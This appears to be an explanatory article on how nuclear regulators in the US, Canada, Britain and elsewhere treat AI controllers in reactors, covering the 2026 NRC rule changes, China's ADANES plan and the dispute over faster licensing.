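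NRC officials find the study fairly reassuring. Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, called the regulations "fairly flexible enough" to adapt to AI, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). The agency's web page, last reviewed on November 5, 2026, describes the framework as generally sufficient. The page now uses the term "super intelligence" where the 2024 study uses "artificial intelligence."

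In a later, more cautious presentation, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, Dennis (2025) says that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers have trouble judging whether an application is complete. His working group considered nine options and preferred new guidance, which could range from a desk guide for staff to a general regulatory guide on AI. It put new rulemaking among the least desirable options, along with making no change, relying on consensus AI standards and revising the existing guides one by one.

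An owner can therefore apply to use a learned controller under current rules, but can't look up how many tests, which faults or what kind of supervisor would satisfy the NRC. Dennis recommends contacting the agency and sharing draft reports before applying.

### What three regulators say about failure

The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) addressed AI in control systems directly in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without human involvement.

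The regulators' examples of systems that rank high on both scales include "AI-optimised control and protection algorithms". An AI tool that helps engineers design a safety system could also cause serious harm, but people have time to check its work. They may be unable to check a control algorithm's output before the plant acts on it. The regulators conclude that such an AI system has to function properly, or that more robust equipment has to limit the harm when it fails.

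It is hard to show that an AI component will work properly. The paper states that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component", which makes it difficult to trust one with any level of integrity. This claim is stronger than the statistics of testing require, because enough failure-free trials can put an upper limit on the failure probability if the trials represent the real plant. But the regulators doubt that testing alone can give significant assurance for most AI systems, because these have too many internal states.

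The regulators therefore focus more on the equipment around the AI. If conventional systems limit its inputs and outputs to a safe range, an owner may be able to trust the whole system without trusting the AI itself. The fixed limit on the feedwater trim follows this approach. The regulators also advise using the simplest technology that can do the job, so an owner would have to explain why a well-tuned conventional control loop wasn't enough. They say that for some uses, the consequences of failure may be so serious that AI would be very hard to justify.

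The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and approval in one of the three countries wouldn't bind the other two.

### The 2026 changes in the United States

In Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, President Trump told the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. By September 2026, the agency had nearly finished proposing the new rules, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. Few of the main changes directly concern reactor control.

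| Change | Stage in 2026 | Bearing on learned control |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed in July | Some parts affect design criteria, rod accidents and plant changes |
| Microreactor licensing | Proposed in April | Indirect, through faster review of reactors that may want remote operation |
| Reuse of evidence from government-authorised reactors | Final in October | Indirect, through evidence from demonstration reactors |
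| Contested hearings | Final in November | None directly |
| Reactor safety advisory committee | Issued in November, due to take effect in February 2027 | Indirect, through who reviews new technology |

The July proposal is the most relevant. Power Magazine counts 17 measures in it, including changes to emergency planning, siting and licence renewal that have little to do with control. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, applicants could depart from the General Design Criteria without a formal exemption. These include Criterion 24, which keeps protection systems separate from control systems. The safety argument for a learned controller depends heavily on that separation. The NRC would still review each design, but an applicant could more easily argue for a different arrangement.

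The proposal would also change criterion 28, which limits how much reactivity the control systems can add. Applicants would no longer have to analyse the sudden ejection or dropping of a control rod, and could propose another accident instead. This could improve the analysis of a microreactor with control drums. If a learned controller moves the drums, a good substitute would be a command to turn them all outward at full speed. An applicant could also propose a milder accident, so the effect on safety would depend on which accidents the NRC accepted.

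Another measure concerns section 50.59, which determines when an owner can change a plant without prior approval. The owner could use quantitative risk results to show that a change adds no more than a minimal amount to the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions. This would be hard to do for a learned controller if nobody can quantify its failure probability.

If feedwater control fails once in ten years and the owner may increase that frequency by no more than 10%, the learned trim can cause at most one extra failure every 100 years. Showing this with 99% confidence would take 460 reactor-years of operation without a failure. The owner would do better to assume that the trim always fails in the worst way its limiter allows, and to show that the plant tolerates it.

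The proposal's executive summary mentions no change to the section 50.59 test for malfunctions with a different result. A trim acting on every steam generator could still fail that test. Under a new option described in the summary, owners with an acceptable programme for checking their computer models could change some analysis methods without NRC review. This would make the quality of their simulators even more important.

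Owners can already request alternatives to the IEEE 603 requirements for safety systems. The proposal would extend that option to the rest of the rule on codes and standards, so it would change little for a learned controller.

*NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* (Acharya, 2026) reports that the April proposal aims to license small advanced reactors within six months to a year. The November rule sets schedules and deadlines for contested hearings. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) says it applies to proceedings that the NRC announces on or after December 3. A dispute over a learned controller could go to such a hearing, but the rule doesn't change what the controller has to do.

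### The safety advisory committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a panel of outside experts that reviews reactor safety for the NRC. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a November 17 rule that limits the committee to reviews required by law and focuses it on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by December 17.

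A new reactor designed around a learned controller would probably qualify as novel. An existing plant would more likely add such a controller through a licence amendment. The rule deletes the wording that allowed the NRC to refer amendments to the committee, but the Commission can still ask the committee for a particular review.

The committee also loses its review of the NRC's safety research, held every three years, and its power to recommend a new rule and get a response within 90 days. If it saw several applicants relying on the same weak testing method, it would have fewer formal ways to raise the problem. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule and says it reflects the committee's mission to advise on advanced technologies.

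### Britain and the international bodies

British nuclear regulation sets goals instead of prescribing most technical details. An owner has to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, so a learned controller would need a convincing safety case more than permission to use a particular technique. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation has run a pilot "sandbox", in which regulators and developers discussed possible AI uses but did not rule on a real application.

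The IAEA's technical report *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* is part of a series on good practices, technical advances and practical experience, which is separate from the agency's safety standards. The IAEA also has a working group on AI within a network that promotes innovation at operating plants.

In 2023, the IEC published TR 63468, a technical report on AI applications in nuclear facilities. IEC technical reports set no requirements, so a designer still has to rely on the standards for conventional software and control systems.

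A newer collaboration between the US, French and German authorities covers the use of language processing in nuclear oversight. The American part uses it to classify and analyse written reports of plant events, and experts make the final judgement. This could help regulators find patterns in past failures, but it doesn't provide a method for approving a controller.

### China's ADANES announcement

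In July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, at an AI conference in Shanghai. ADANES is a type of nuclear plant, and AI is a proposed part of it, though *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) calls ADANES an AI system for controlling reactors. The description of the AI comes from a report in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. The report lists five layers: shared data, models of the plant's physics, control of physical equipment, coordination of AI agents, and continuous evolution.

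In an accelerator-driven plant, a particle beam supplies neutrons to a core that can't sustain a chain reaction alone. Its steady power is proportional to

S / (1 − k)

where S is the rate at which the beam supplies neutrons. Suppose k is 0.97 and a control error raises it to 0.971. The power increases by about 3.4% and then levels off. In an ordinary reactor running steadily, a similar error would make the power keep growing until feedback or the rods stopped it.

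This design therefore tolerates small reactivity errors well, whether or not it uses AI. Doubling the beam's intensity would still roughly double the power, so the beam would need its own fixed limit. The fuel would also keep producing decay heat after the beam stopped.

The announcement describes a plan, and Zaremba names no operating reactor that the system controls. Wang Shoujun, president of the Chinese Nuclear Society, says that AI "will play a core role" throughout the life of nuclear plants, but China is still developing a platform for verifying the engineering. The "continuous evolution" layer needs explaining because it seems to conflict with freezing the tested version.

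### What plants use AI for

Nuclear plants use AI mostly to handle information. Diablo Canyon in California adopted a tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon that searches the plant's many technical and regulatory documents. Other programs, such as Nuclearn's, help sort the thousands of reports staff write about defects and other problems. The vendors say their products don't touch the reactor controls.

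The three regulators' paper similarly found limited experience with AI in nuclear safety and security applications in 2024, and much ongoing research into possible uses.

A program with no access to the controls can still affect safety. Suppose a plant writes 100 urgent reports a year and the program that sorts its reports misses 2% of them. Two urgent problems a year would then wait in the wrong queue unless a person noticed them. The regulators give a similar example, in which AI recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which trips the reactor and puts extra demands on the protection system. Owners therefore need to check both an AI tool's connections to equipment and the decisions that follow from its advice.

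### The dispute over faster licensing

Supporters of learned control argue that existing rules are adequate as long as an independent protection system can trip the reactor whatever the controller does, as it could in the PUR-1 test. The NRC's view of its own framework is broadly compatible with this argument. The argument is weakest where a trip offers little protection, as with boron dilution in a shut-down reactor.

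The best-known critics focus mainly on licensing. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, specialists in safety-critical software, wrote *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They object to weakening nuclear regulation to supply data centres with electricity sooner, and to using generative AI to produce licensing documents faster. Khlaaf argues that licensing is a process and not just a set of documents. Engineers find problems while working out why a plant is safe, and may find fewer if a program drafts the explanation for them.

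Companies already sell such tools. Zaremba describes one from Microsoft and NVIDIA that drafts licensing documents and looks for gaps in them. Developers hope to shorten a slow, expensive licensing process. A tool that finds missing material could also improve an application if engineers check its work.

This criticism affects the argument for relying on the protection system, though it doesn't show that a learned controller would be unsafe. The trip limits come from the plant's safety analysis. If a hurried or poorly checked analysis set a limit too high, the protection system could work as designed and still act too late to correct the controller's mistake.

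The Union of Concerned Scientists has opposed much of the NRC's overhaul. Edwin Lyman, the Union's nuclear safety director, warned when the executive order appeared that it would compromise the NRC's independence. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* also lists the Union among the sceptics of the October rule, which lets applicants use test data and analysis from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Defense Department has authorised.

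Opponents of the October rule feared that it would bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the data might be classified. They also pointed out that government reactors may have different risk thresholds and containment arrangements, and said safety standards could fall. FedScoop doesn't attribute each objection to a particular group. None of the objections is specifically about learned control, but a similar problem could arise if an applicant used a demonstration reactor's record to support a controller for a larger plant with different fuel, feedback or cooling.

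The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that the rule delegates none of its decisions to other agencies. It also added a subsection clarifying that applicants must meet the same safety requirements as before. Supporters, including the reactor developers Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, said that traditional licensing was slow and expensive. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh has defended the July proposal on similar grounds, saying in an NRC announcement that the regulations haven't kept pace with new technology and energy needs.

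The NRC's answer settles what the October rule requires, but reviewers also need enough time and experience to apply it. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks" and that there was a limit to what the remaining staff could do. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Reviewing a learned controller would require people who understand reactor physics, control engineering and machine learning, and the NRC has not yet said what evidence it would accept.
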